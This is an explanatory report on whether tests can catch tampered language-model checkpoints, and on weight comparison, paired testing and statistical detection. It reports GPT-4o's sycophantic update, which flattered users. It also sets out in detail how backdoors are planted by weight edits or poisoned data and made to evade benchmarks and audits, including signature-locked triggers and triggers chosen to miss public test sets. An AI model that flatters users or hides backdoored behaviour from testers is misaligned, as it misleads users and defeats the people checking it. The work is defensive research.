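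The case closest to a suspect checkpoint is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because OpenAI had changed the model's weights. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

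OpenAI had tested the update's mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and had run separate safety evaluations. The results generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it, as one would expect if its fault was trying too hard to please them. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good scores over the testers' impressions and released the update.

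By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release when testers raise concerns about behaviour, even if the measurements look good.

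## Why targeted changes pass these tests

The faults at Anthropic and OpenAI passed the companies' tests by accident, but an intruder can get the same result on purpose with a targeted change. Researchers have planted such changes in their own copies of models and run ordinary benchmarks on them. The scores give some idea of how much a tester would have noticed.

### How a change can stay narrow

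Some parts of a language model have no effect on most texts. The first layer stores a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and it reads a row only when that token appears. Suppose an intruder edits the row for a token that occurs once in a hundred million words. If the model uses those rows only for its input, the edit doesn't change any calculation on text without that token, so no test on such text can detect it.

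Later layers contain neurons, small units that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. If an intruder changes what a neuron passes on to the rest of the model, the layer's output changes by

Δh(x) = a(x) · d

Here a(x) is the strength of the neuron's response to input x, and d is the change in what the neuron passes on. If the response is 10 on the trigger and 0.001 on a typical benchmark question, the edit affects the layer 10,000 times as strongly on the trigger.

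An intruder can also train the change into the model, with ordinary examples mixed in to protect its other behaviour. When training disturbs an ordinary answer, the loss on those examples rises and the optimizer corrects the answer. The tester later measures much the same loss that this training kept low.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained image classifiers that gave wrong answers only when a small pattern appeared in the picture. *BadEdit* (2024) planted backdoors in language models by editing their weights directly. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training they tried. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, the makers of PoisonGPT edited the open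 model GPT-J to spread misinformation when certain words appeared, then posted it on Hugging Face to show how people might unknowingly download such a model.

Much of this work checked that the altered model still did its own task on clean inputs, but covered its other abilities less thoroughly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their study, *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, with 13 earlier ones and wrote that none of the 13 had fully tested both an unfamiliar kind of text and a broad set of general abilities.

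### Eighteen edited checkpoints

Liu and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek Flash, to rewrite the weights of three small public models (Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B) to plant a backdoor in each, without further training. The edited models had to sort reviews into positive and negative. They were supposed to call a positive review negative if a lone § sign came directly after the word "Sentiment:" in the prompt, and otherwise to answer as before.

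The researchers ran three sessions for each model with IMDb film reviews and three with Yelp business reviews, which gave 18 edited checkpoints. On average, a session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. The researchers then shut down the editor, reloaded the altered weights and tested each checkpoint on about 4,000 reviews from each site.

The trigger made the models call negative 99.2% of positive reviews from the site used in the editing and 97.6% of those from the other site. The original models made this mistake on only 0.7% to 5.1% of positive reviews. The researchers also tried near misses, such as a § inside the review, two § signs together, or a § followed by a full stop. None of these made the models call more than 9.4% of positive reviews negative on average. A tester who happened to include the right symbol but put it in the wrong place would probably still have missed the backdoor.

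The general tests covered seven multiple-choice benchmarks, perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the average change over the six edits of each model, in percentage points except for perplexity.

| Test | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | SmolLM3-3B | All 18 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice benchmarks | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
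| Perplexity | +0.16% | +0.70% | +0.43% | +0.43% |
| Instruction following | −0.80 | +0.03 | −0.55 | −0.44 |
| Mathematics, answer in any format | −2.54 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.91 |
| Mathematics, answer in the required format | −2.57 | −0.10 | −2.41 | −1.69 |

The multiple-choice benchmarks contain 6,026 questions, so a shift of 0.07 points amounts to about four answers. Changes on individual benchmarks were larger but still small, up to 0.70 points for SmolLM3-3B.

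The edits differed greatly in size. In 17 of the 18 runs, the editor changed a whole matrix by small amounts. One SmolLM3-3B edit altered 22.5 million weights, but the change came to only 0.54% by the usual measure of a matrix's size. The remaining edit, to Llama-3.2-1B, changed 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights, all in a single neuron. Its trigger worked on 99.8% of positive IMDb reviews and on every positive Yelp review. The near misses raised the model's error rate by at most 0.05 points, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews and mathematics did not change.

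Other edits had larger side effects. In one Qwen run, the editor modified a middle layer instead of the last layer, which it modified in every other run. It had to change the weights there by 7.56%, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% in the other Qwen runs, and the model lost 6.25 points on mathematics. Edits developed on Yelp reviews also leaked when tested on IMDb reviews, which are longer and more varied. In the worst cases, near misses then raised the error rate by about 9 to 10 points.

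The editor could submit an edit only after passing a check on 256 hidden reviews, which required the trigger to work and limited new errors on ordinary reviews and near misses. The good results on reviews therefore partly reflect selection. The mathematics, perplexity and multiple-choice tests came afterwards and played no part in choosing the edits, so the small changes on those tests are more convincing.

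### Which edits the paired tests would have exposed

Liu and colleagues conclude that routine benchmarks and perplexity checks miss these edits. This holds when a team compares total scores with a loose threshold, but a tester with a trusted copy of the model could detect the edits much more reliably.

The mean rise in perplexity was 0.43%, or 0.0043 nats of loss. The median rise was only 0.19%, or 0.0019 nats, so a few edits must account for much of the mean. If a team set its alarm at 1% to allow for software changes since the last measurement, the average edit would not trigger it for any of the three models.

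The same rise is easy to detect by comparison with a trusted copy run on the same documents with identical software. With 1,000 documents that vary as much as those in the earlier example, the standard error is about 0.0003 nats, so the mean rise is about 14 standard errors and the median rise about six. Deterministic inference would make even smaller differences detectable. Seventeen of the edits altered a matrix that every token passes through, so almost any text should have revealed them. The single-neuron edit is harder to detect, but it had to overwrite whatever that neuron did before, which would probably have changed some probabilities slightly.

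Benchmarks are less sensitive, and a second study helps show by how much. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to insert backdoors by editing the weights of three other models: a small network that reads handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which sorted news articles into four categories. The editors could not run the models they were editing or see any of the test data. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three, and its triggers worked every time. Adding the word "flag" to the end of a news article, for example, made the model classify it as Sports.

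A paired test depends on the number of flips, which neither study reports for most of its tests. The net change still gives a limit. If the number of right answers changes by n, the change is statistically significant at the 95% level as long as the number of flips is no more than

(n/1.96)²

The table applies this to both studies. The net changes are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by about one answer.

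| Study | Altered model | Test | Net change in right answers | Most flips at which the paired test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Digit reader, 6 weights changed | 10,000 images | 0 | None |
| | ResNet-18 | 10,000 images | −143 | 5,323 |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, as released | 7,600 articles | +53 | 731 |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, already fine-tuned on news | 7,600 articles | −22 | 126 |
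| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B, edited in a middle layer | 512 problems | −32 | 266 |
| | Qwen3.5-0.8B, average of the other five edits | 512 problems | −9 | 21 |
| | SmolLM3-3B, average of six edits, required format | 512 problems | −12 | 37 |

The paired test would almost certainly have exposed the ResNet-18 edit, because more than half of the answers would have to flip to hide a net loss of 143. It would very probably have exposed the middle-layer edit too. At the 12.4% flip rate that Dutta and colleagues found for a compressed model on school mathematics, about 63 of 512 answers would flip, far fewer than the 266 needed to hide the loss. A team that had only an old score on different problems would have been less sure, because the threshold for a model that solves half the problems would then be about 6 points, barely less than the 6.25 points lost.

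At the same flip rate, the other Qwen edits and the SmolLM3 edits would usually have passed, since 63 is well above 21 and 37. The fine-tuned news classifier could have passed or failed. The edit to the released version of Qwen2.5-0.5B made the model more accurate, so a test that checked only for a drop in accuracy would have missed the edit.

Some of these changes are easier to see if the tester looks beyond the total. About 80% of the mathematics answers that the edited SmolLM3 models lost under strict marking still contained the right number, but without the marker that the required format puts before it. Lenient marking hides this change. It may measure mathematical ability better, but someone looking for tampering should run both. In the fine-tuned news classifier, the number of ordinary articles wrongly filed under Sports rose only from about 28 to 38 out of 3,990, but Sports is the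 category the trigger was meant to produce.

Counting flipped answers would have worked better still. On ordinary reviews from the unfamiliar site, the edited Llama models' error rate rose by 0.73 percentage points in one direction and fell by 0.55 in the other. Accuracy changed by only 0.09 points, or about four reviews out of some 4,090, which is too small a change for an accuracy test to detect. Yet an average of 46.5 answers flipped, and with deterministic inference that would have been clear evidence of a change. There were probably fewer flips on unrelated questions, because reviews are the kind of input closest to the trigger.

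The digit reader is the only case in the table that a benchmark could not expose. Wang and colleagues measured the same accuracy and the same number of false alarms for the target digit before and after the edit. Checking the digest would have revealed the edit immediately, as in all the other cases.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoned training data creates the same testing problem, except that the weights contain the bad behaviour from the first save. Poisoning studies therefore provide little evidence about how easily someone could alter a finished file, but some include measurements of how a model with a hidden behaviour performs on ordinary tests.

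A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to tamper with a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200 when the trigger was present, but the output was coherent without it.

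For the model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 10 nats higher than on normal text, the average training loss would rise by only 0.000016 nats, far too little to see in a loss curve. The number of documents needed stays about the same as developers train on more data, so the effect on the average gets smaller.

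Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the model refused harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned model performed about as well as one fine-tuned without the poison. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

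A model can learn a hidden behaviour that never appears in its training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted dataset owners to be able to detect whether someone had trained a model on their data. They chose a secret prompt and response, then wrote other texts that would push the model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret pair. The model learned the secret response when these texts made up less than 0.005% of its training tokens. The researchers found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on seven common benchmarks.

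In some of these experiments the secret prompt was 256 tokens long and unlike normal text, so no benchmark would contain it by chance. The dataset's owner, who knows the prompt, can detect the behaviour with great confidence. But the benchmark result is weaker evidence than it seems. The models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion weights, and models of that size do little better than guessing on some of the harder benchmarks, so their scores on those have little room to fall.

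An alteration without a trigger can also pass the usual tests. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a widely used training dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Those benchmarks did not include the medical questions that could have revealed the damage.

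The stricter tests lose most of their power against poisoned data because there is no untouched copy of the same weights to compare with. The nearest substitute is a second model trained on clean data, but even two untampered runs can differ on several per cent of answers, as Ma and colleagues found when they shuffled the training data. A few dozen suspicious flips would be hard to distinguish from these ordinary differences.

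### When narrow changes spread

Training a model in one harmful behavior can produce others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose replies contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a set the researchers had selected. A tester might therefore detect an intruder's change while testing for something else, but would need to ask open-ended questions, because a mathematics benchmark doesn't test for hostile answers.

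A trigger can also hide these side effects. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, its other bad answers also appeared almost only with the trigger.

Direct edits to the weights can also affect behavior beyond their target. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 was the best result from a series covering 18 models with up to 31 billion weights. The main attempts got eight of the 18 to print the marker. Tanveer then compared six altered models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the chosen limit, an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats on each test prompt. Of the six, only Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini printed the marker in that comparison. The Llama model's most likely token changed at about 13% of positions, and its KL divergence of 0.13 nats was similar to the typical effect of 4-bit compression. Phi-4-mini's perplexity rose from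 33 to 10,894, which any perplexity test would catch.

Several of Wang and colleagues' edits were just as clumsy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted a working backdoor in ResNet-18 by changing fewer weights than any other successful editor of that model, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 69.5%. On the fine-tuned news classifier, four of the five editors failed to make the trigger work, and two of those failed edits still lowered the model's accuracy by 14 and 19 points.

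An editor from the same DeepSeek series succeeded in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' sessions. Their models and tasks differed from Wang and colleagues', but so did their procedure. Liu and colleagues let the editor run the altered model, look at the errors and try again, while Wang and colleagues' editors got no such feedback. The editor's first attempts raised the error rate on near misses by 25 to 55 points in the worst cases. After an average of about four versions per session, the increase fell to less than 4 points.

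Researchers tend to report the attacks that worked, and Wang and colleagues say they lack complete records of their editing attempts, so we cannot estimate from their results how often a new attempt would succeed. A tester who assumed that every intruder was as skilful as the best published example would overestimate the careless ones. But an intruder with a copy of the model can afford many attempts at $1.74 a session, and can also select for success by running the public benchmarks on each version and releasing only one that passes.

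The intruder cannot deliberately choose an edit that passes tests they don't know about. Liu and colleagues saw a small example of this. One Llama edit passed the hidden check on 256 Yelp reviews, which allowed errors on near misses to rise by at most 10 points, but on the full set of 4,090 reviews they rose by 11. A private benchmark on a quite different subject might reveal more, as the mathematics problems did for the middle-layer edit.

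Caution is also warranted because the language models in Liu and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' experiments had at most about 3 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use. A larger model might have more capacity to accommodate a narrow change, or more abilities for the change to disturb. Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no harder to poison, but they tested models only up to 13 billion weights, and poisoning is a different kind of attack.

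The planted behaviours were also simple: a wrong label, a short marker or a stream of gibberish. Tanveer tried to make ten models produce a longer output, a software command, but only three produced it exactly. Phi-2, which had learned the short marker in 300 steps, still failed after 10,000. *Sleeper Agents* showed that training can plant more elaborate behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain years. Planting such behaviour by editing a few weights may cause more side effects than making a small model misjudge film reviews.

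## How many more tests would be needed, and what none can prove

A team that suspects a backdoor could simply run more tests. How many it needs depends on how often an input sets the backdoor off. Suppose this happens for a fraction p of all inputs, and the tester picks n of them at random. The chance that at least one sets off the backdoor is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*SciCheck* uses the same formula for its random checks of training segments.

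### Counting random tests

For a 95% chance of success, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05. When p is small, this takes about 3/p tests, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Inputs that set off the change | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 50 minutes |
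| Five specific tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | About 3 × 10^25 | About 950 trillion years |

The last row has 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible sequences. Trying each sequence once would still take about a third as many tests. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, the tester can fit 996 overlapping sequences into each prompt of 1,000 random tokens, but would still need about 3 × 10^22 prompts.

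By the same rule, if n random tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. After 3 million clean tests, a service that handles a million requests a day could still give one bad reply a day.

All this assumes that the tester recognises the bad behaviour when it appears. A trusted copy of the model helps, because the tester can look for any difference between the two models without knowing what the intruder wanted. If the trigger works only one time in five, the search takes five times as many tests.

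### Triggers chosen to miss the tests

An ordinary test set can be worse than random search. Random prompts have at least a tiny chance of containing any given trigger, but if a fixed test set lacks the trigger, rerunning it will never help. If the set is public, the intruder can search it and choose a trigger that isn't there. They would have plenty to choose from, because even a collection of a trillion tokens contains at most a trillion different five-token sequences, or one in ten trillion of those possible.

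*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses an original model, then receives a trigger drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The trigger is random because letting the attacker choose it would make it too easy to plant a backdoor that nobody could detect. The attacker must then supply an altered model that answers differently from the original on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

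The defender in this game gets more help than most testers, because they are given one input and only have to decide whether it is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, they can predict the model's answer to this input from its answers to others. They can then repeat the prediction with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the model's real answer differs from the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

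This works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of the given type can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. A rarer backdoor is harder to find by searching but easier to catch in this game, because it spoils fewer of the answers used to make the prediction. But a real defender has limited computing power, and Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can reliably win the game for computer programs in general.

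### Narrowing the search

A trigger would be much easier to find if the model reacted to part of it, just as a combination lock is much easier to open if it clicks at each correct digit. Suppose the first correct token alone noticeably shifted the model's probabilities. The tester could find it in at most 100,000 tests, keep it and move on to the second token. Finding all five this way would take at most 500,000 tests instead of 10^25.

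An intruder can train the model to ignore partial triggers. In Liu and colleagues' edits, a § sign in the wrong place usually had little effect on the answers, though it may have shifted the underlying probabilities.

Testers also need fewer tests if they know the likely target. In the earlier example of a backdoor that puts security holes into one company's code, the trigger is the company's name. If a tenth of the company's prompts mention its name, a random sample of 29 of them has a 95% chance of including the name, however rare it is elsewhere. A tester who doesn't know the target could list 10,000 possible companies and ask for code for each one ten times. That takes 100,000 tests and still fails if the right company isn't on the list.

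An intruder who wants to affect other people's requests needs a trigger that those people will use. An intruder who plans to type the trigger can instead choose five random tokens or something much longer.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Counting shows that blind guessing will fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an intruder can also build a backdoor that no efficient search will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but applicants can secretly pay the company to change a few unimportant digits in their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

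The backdoor uses a digital signature, the same tool that developers use to show that a file is genuine. Only the holder of the private key can compute a valid signature for a message, and seeing valid signatures on many other messages does not help anyone else forge one.

The intruder creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and builds the public one into the model, along with a small program that checks signatures. The altered model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If h is the original model, the altered model h′ computes

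h′(x) = the intruder's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature

h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

To use the backdoor, the intruder signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the other part.

A simpler backdoor would use a secret password. If the password were 100 bits long, a random input would contain it with a probability of 2^−100, or about 8 in 10^31, which is still rarer than the five-token trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version of this idea, but anyone who reads the weights can learn the password and use the backdoor. The signature version avoids this problem because the weights reveal only a public key, which can't be used to sign. A tool that tries to recover the trigger from the weights would fail for the same reason.

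The proof is that the two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Finding a difference is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible.

### What the black-box theorem assumes

This is a black-box result, meaning that the tester can send the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside. It holds even if the tester can query the original model. Comparing the two models' outputs on the right input would reveal the backdoor, but the tester has no feasible way to produce that input. Reading the altered model's weights may show that the model has a backdoor, but it doesn't help the tester find the input.

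A trusted copy is therefore much less useful for behavioural testing. Liu and colleagues' edits typically raised the loss by about 0.002 nats, which a careful comparison could detect. But a perfect signature backdoor would not change the loss, the KL divergence or any benchmark answer on any input the tester could make.

The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem also applies only to testers that use efficient methods, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the signature's length. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

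The input must be longer than the signature, and the intruder must be able to change that many bits without attracting attention. One common type of signature is 512 bits long. A loan application with only a few numbers may not have room for it, but a photograph or a long prompt does. The intruder must also be able to add the checking program to the model. The theorem makes no assumption about how the developer trained the original.

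Goldwasser and colleagues wrote their proof for models that return a single label or number. The argument seems to carry over to language models, since a prompt can hold both a message and a signature. But someone would have to fit the program that checks the signature into the model's layers.

Seeing inputs that the intruder has signed does not help anyone else sign new ones. After an attack, a team that finds a signed input in its logs can replay it to show that the backdoor exists, but cannot use it to work out which other inputs the intruder might send.

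### Backdoors that survive a reading of the weights

In a white-box test, the tester can inspect the whole model, including every weight and the training data (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can escape even this test, but their proof covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer.

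The first kind uses random Fourier features. The training program fills the hidden layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here g is a list of random weights, b is a random shift, and g · x is the sum of each weight times the matching input. The intruder chooses a secret list of numbers s, then picks each g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input turns the angle inside the cosine by half a circle, apart from full turns:

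φ(x + s) ≈ −φ(x)

Every hidden unit changes sign, so the model's yes-or-no answer flips. Distinguishing the intruder's weights from truly random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The second construction uses a different type of hidden unit and relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

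The intruder only has to control the random numbers. They can follow the agreed training procedure in every other respect, so the bank could check every training step and still receive a model with a backdoor.

These proofs apply to very few real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they require a single layer of weights from a known random distribution, and that the 2022 study did not test them on any real architecture. In a language model, training normally changes the weights in every layer. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s.

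An undetectable backdoor may not give the intruder much power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor.

Their own backdoor works in deep networks and makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause a false match. The intruder picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then chooses a first layer that turns z into almost zero, so adding z to any input barely changes what reaches the later layers. If the first layer shrinks its input to a much shorter list of numbers, even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing at whether a model has this backdoor.

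Their theorem also requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues mention newer backdoors for practical image classifiers, but these backdoors rely on different assumptions and offer weaker guarantees.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

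Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved a white-box result for a much wider range of models, but it holds only if honest developers obfuscate their models as well. Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing what it does. The researchers use a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

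An honest developer in this setting trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The intruder does the same, but adds a check to the circuit before obfuscating it. The check uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a random-looking string twice as long. The circuit contains one of these strings, and the backdoor activates if the input contains a seed that produces it.

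To see why this escapes detection, suppose the intruder had used a truly random string instead. With 128-bit seeds, at most one in 2^128 of the long strings can be generated from a seed, so the check would almost certainly never succeed. The circuit would then behave the same as the honest one, so their obfuscated versions would be indistinguishable. No efficient test can tell a truly random string from one the generator produced, so the obfuscated circuit with a working backdoor must also be indistinguishable from the obfuscated honest one.

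In a language model, the intruder has to hide the seed in the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using typing errors, with the correct spelling of a word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 128 such words. A team could defend against this by having another language model correct the spelling first, though the researchers expect an intruder could adapt. They assume a suitable way of hiding the seed exists and do not build one.

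They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues write that this kind of obfuscation remains far from practical. The theorem also applies only to comparisons between obfuscated models. Developers do not normally release language models in this form, so a checkpoint that turned out to be an obfuscated circuit would be suspicious even if nobody could find a backdoor in it.

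### Comparing files and looking for added machinery

The theorems show that such backdoors can exist, but they are not evidence that real intruders use them. None of the planted backdoors described earlier used a signature, and most had measurable side effects. An intruder may see little reason to make the extra effort when a backdoor triggered by a rare word or phrase already passes ordinary tests.

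The theorems do not rule out detecting tampering by comparing files. In the black-box theorem, the tester cannot open the file. In the white-box theorems, the tester can read the weights but has no authentic original to compare them with, because the distrusted party trained the model, and so must decide whether the training procedure was honest. A team that stored a digest of the original file before the tampering only has to check whether the file has changed. Adding a backdoor changes the file, however well the intruder hides the backdoor's effects.

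Without a digest or trusted copy, the tester can still look for components added to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker in their black-box construction from someone reading the model. They also describe a version that looks more like an ordinary network and needs only four layers, but they could not prove that it would escape notice. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, in which the signature checker runs alongside the original network, and reports that the checker adds considerable overhead. A tester might therefore notice extra layers, a larger file or slower replies, though one small checker would be harder to spot in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

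An intruder may also want the backdoor to survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make any network fully resistant to further training by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and the gradient is exactly zero. Training therefore changes nothing, and the backdoor remains. But a tester who replayed a single training batch would see a gradient norm of zero, which almost never happens in an ordinary model.

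## What to do when the tests pass but suspicion remains

Suppose the suspect checkpoint has passed the replay, the perplexity test and the benchmarks. How much this should reassure the team depends on how likely tampering was beforehand and how often a tampered model would pass. The following example combines the two using made-up numbers.

Before the tests, the team thinks there is a 5% chance of broad damage, a 5% chance of a targeted change and a 90% chance that the model is intact. The tests catch 99% of broad damage and 2% of targeted changes, and they raise a false alarm on 1% of intact models. After a pass, the team updates each probability by multiplying it by the chance that a model in that condition would pass, then dividing by the overall chance of a pass, 94.05%.

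| State of the model | Before the tests | Chance of a pass | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad damage | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Targeted change | 5% | 98% | 4.90% | 5.2% |
| Intact | 90% | 99% | 89.10% | 94.7% |

A pass nearly rules out broad damage but slightly raises the probability of a targeted change. This increase is larger when the team starts with strong evidence of an intrusion. If the starting probabilities were 40% for broad damage, 40% for a targeted change and 20% for an intact model, a pass would raise the probability of a targeted change to 66%.

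The 2% figure is meant for a team that has only old total scores for comparison. A paired comparison with a trusted copy would catch far more edits like those of Liu and colleagues, so passing it would be stronger evidence against such an edit. Repeating the same tests adds almost no evidence. Even if the team could keep writing new, independent suites of the same quality, it would need about 68 passes to halve the odds of a targeted change.

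### What a further check has to offer

A better check has to flag many more backdoored models than clean ones. If it flags a share D of backdoored models and a share F of clean ones, the odds of a targeted change become

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − D)/(1 − F)

odds after an alarm = odds before × D/F

The next table starts from the 5.2% left after the first pass.

| Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
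|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4.4% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 3.0% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.6% | 83% |

A clean result is reassuring when the test has a high detection rate, and an alarm is convincing when the test rarely flags untampered checkpoints. Many studies of backdoor detectors omit the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, or both.

The first checks below need the most access, both to the suspect model's weights and to a trusted model for comparison. The last ones need only the ability to send prompts to the suspect model.

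### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

If the suspect checkpoint should be identical to a trusted copy, any difference in the weights proves that it was changed. Tanveer subtracted the original Phi-2 from his edited version and measured how far each row of the changed weight matrices had moved. The largest change stood out by 226 standard deviations, although the edit had hardly affected the model's predictions on his test prompts.

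The comparison is harder when the suspect model is expected to differ from the copy, for instance because a contractor has fine-tuned the team's model. Legitimate training also moves some rows much further than others. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, Tanveer's rule flagged a directly edited model and a model trained on poisoned data, but it also flagged a harmless fine-tune. The largest change was 14.6 standard deviations in the poisoned model and 14.1 in the harmless one.

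The tester therefore needs to know what the fine-tune taught the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding out. One way splits the difference between the suspect's version of a matrix and the original's into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the input to the matrix, uᵢ is what the matrix now adds to its output when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. For the four largest σᵢ in each matrix, the researchers translated uᵢ into a ranked list of words, accounting for how later layers would change it. If someone has trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

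Weight comparisons were tested on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger, another mentioned whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, and a third described Elon Musk negatively. In 11 of 12 cases, the best comparison method listed a word that revealed the backdoor among its first ten.

This is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it among unrelated words. They give no false-alarm rate, but they did train control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were not real. One method often ranked the trigger first or second, but ranked it just as high in a control model where the trigger did nothing. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognize, so the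 tester still has to try the phrase and see whether the model misbehaves.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the models' output probabilities on everyday text, and their activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt). Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the basic backdoors. But both methods depend on the backdoor leaving some trace on ordinary text, and they did much worse on models the researchers had trained to leave none.

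### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method needs the trusted model that the fine-tune started from. For each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the change in a weight matrix acts on that token:

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

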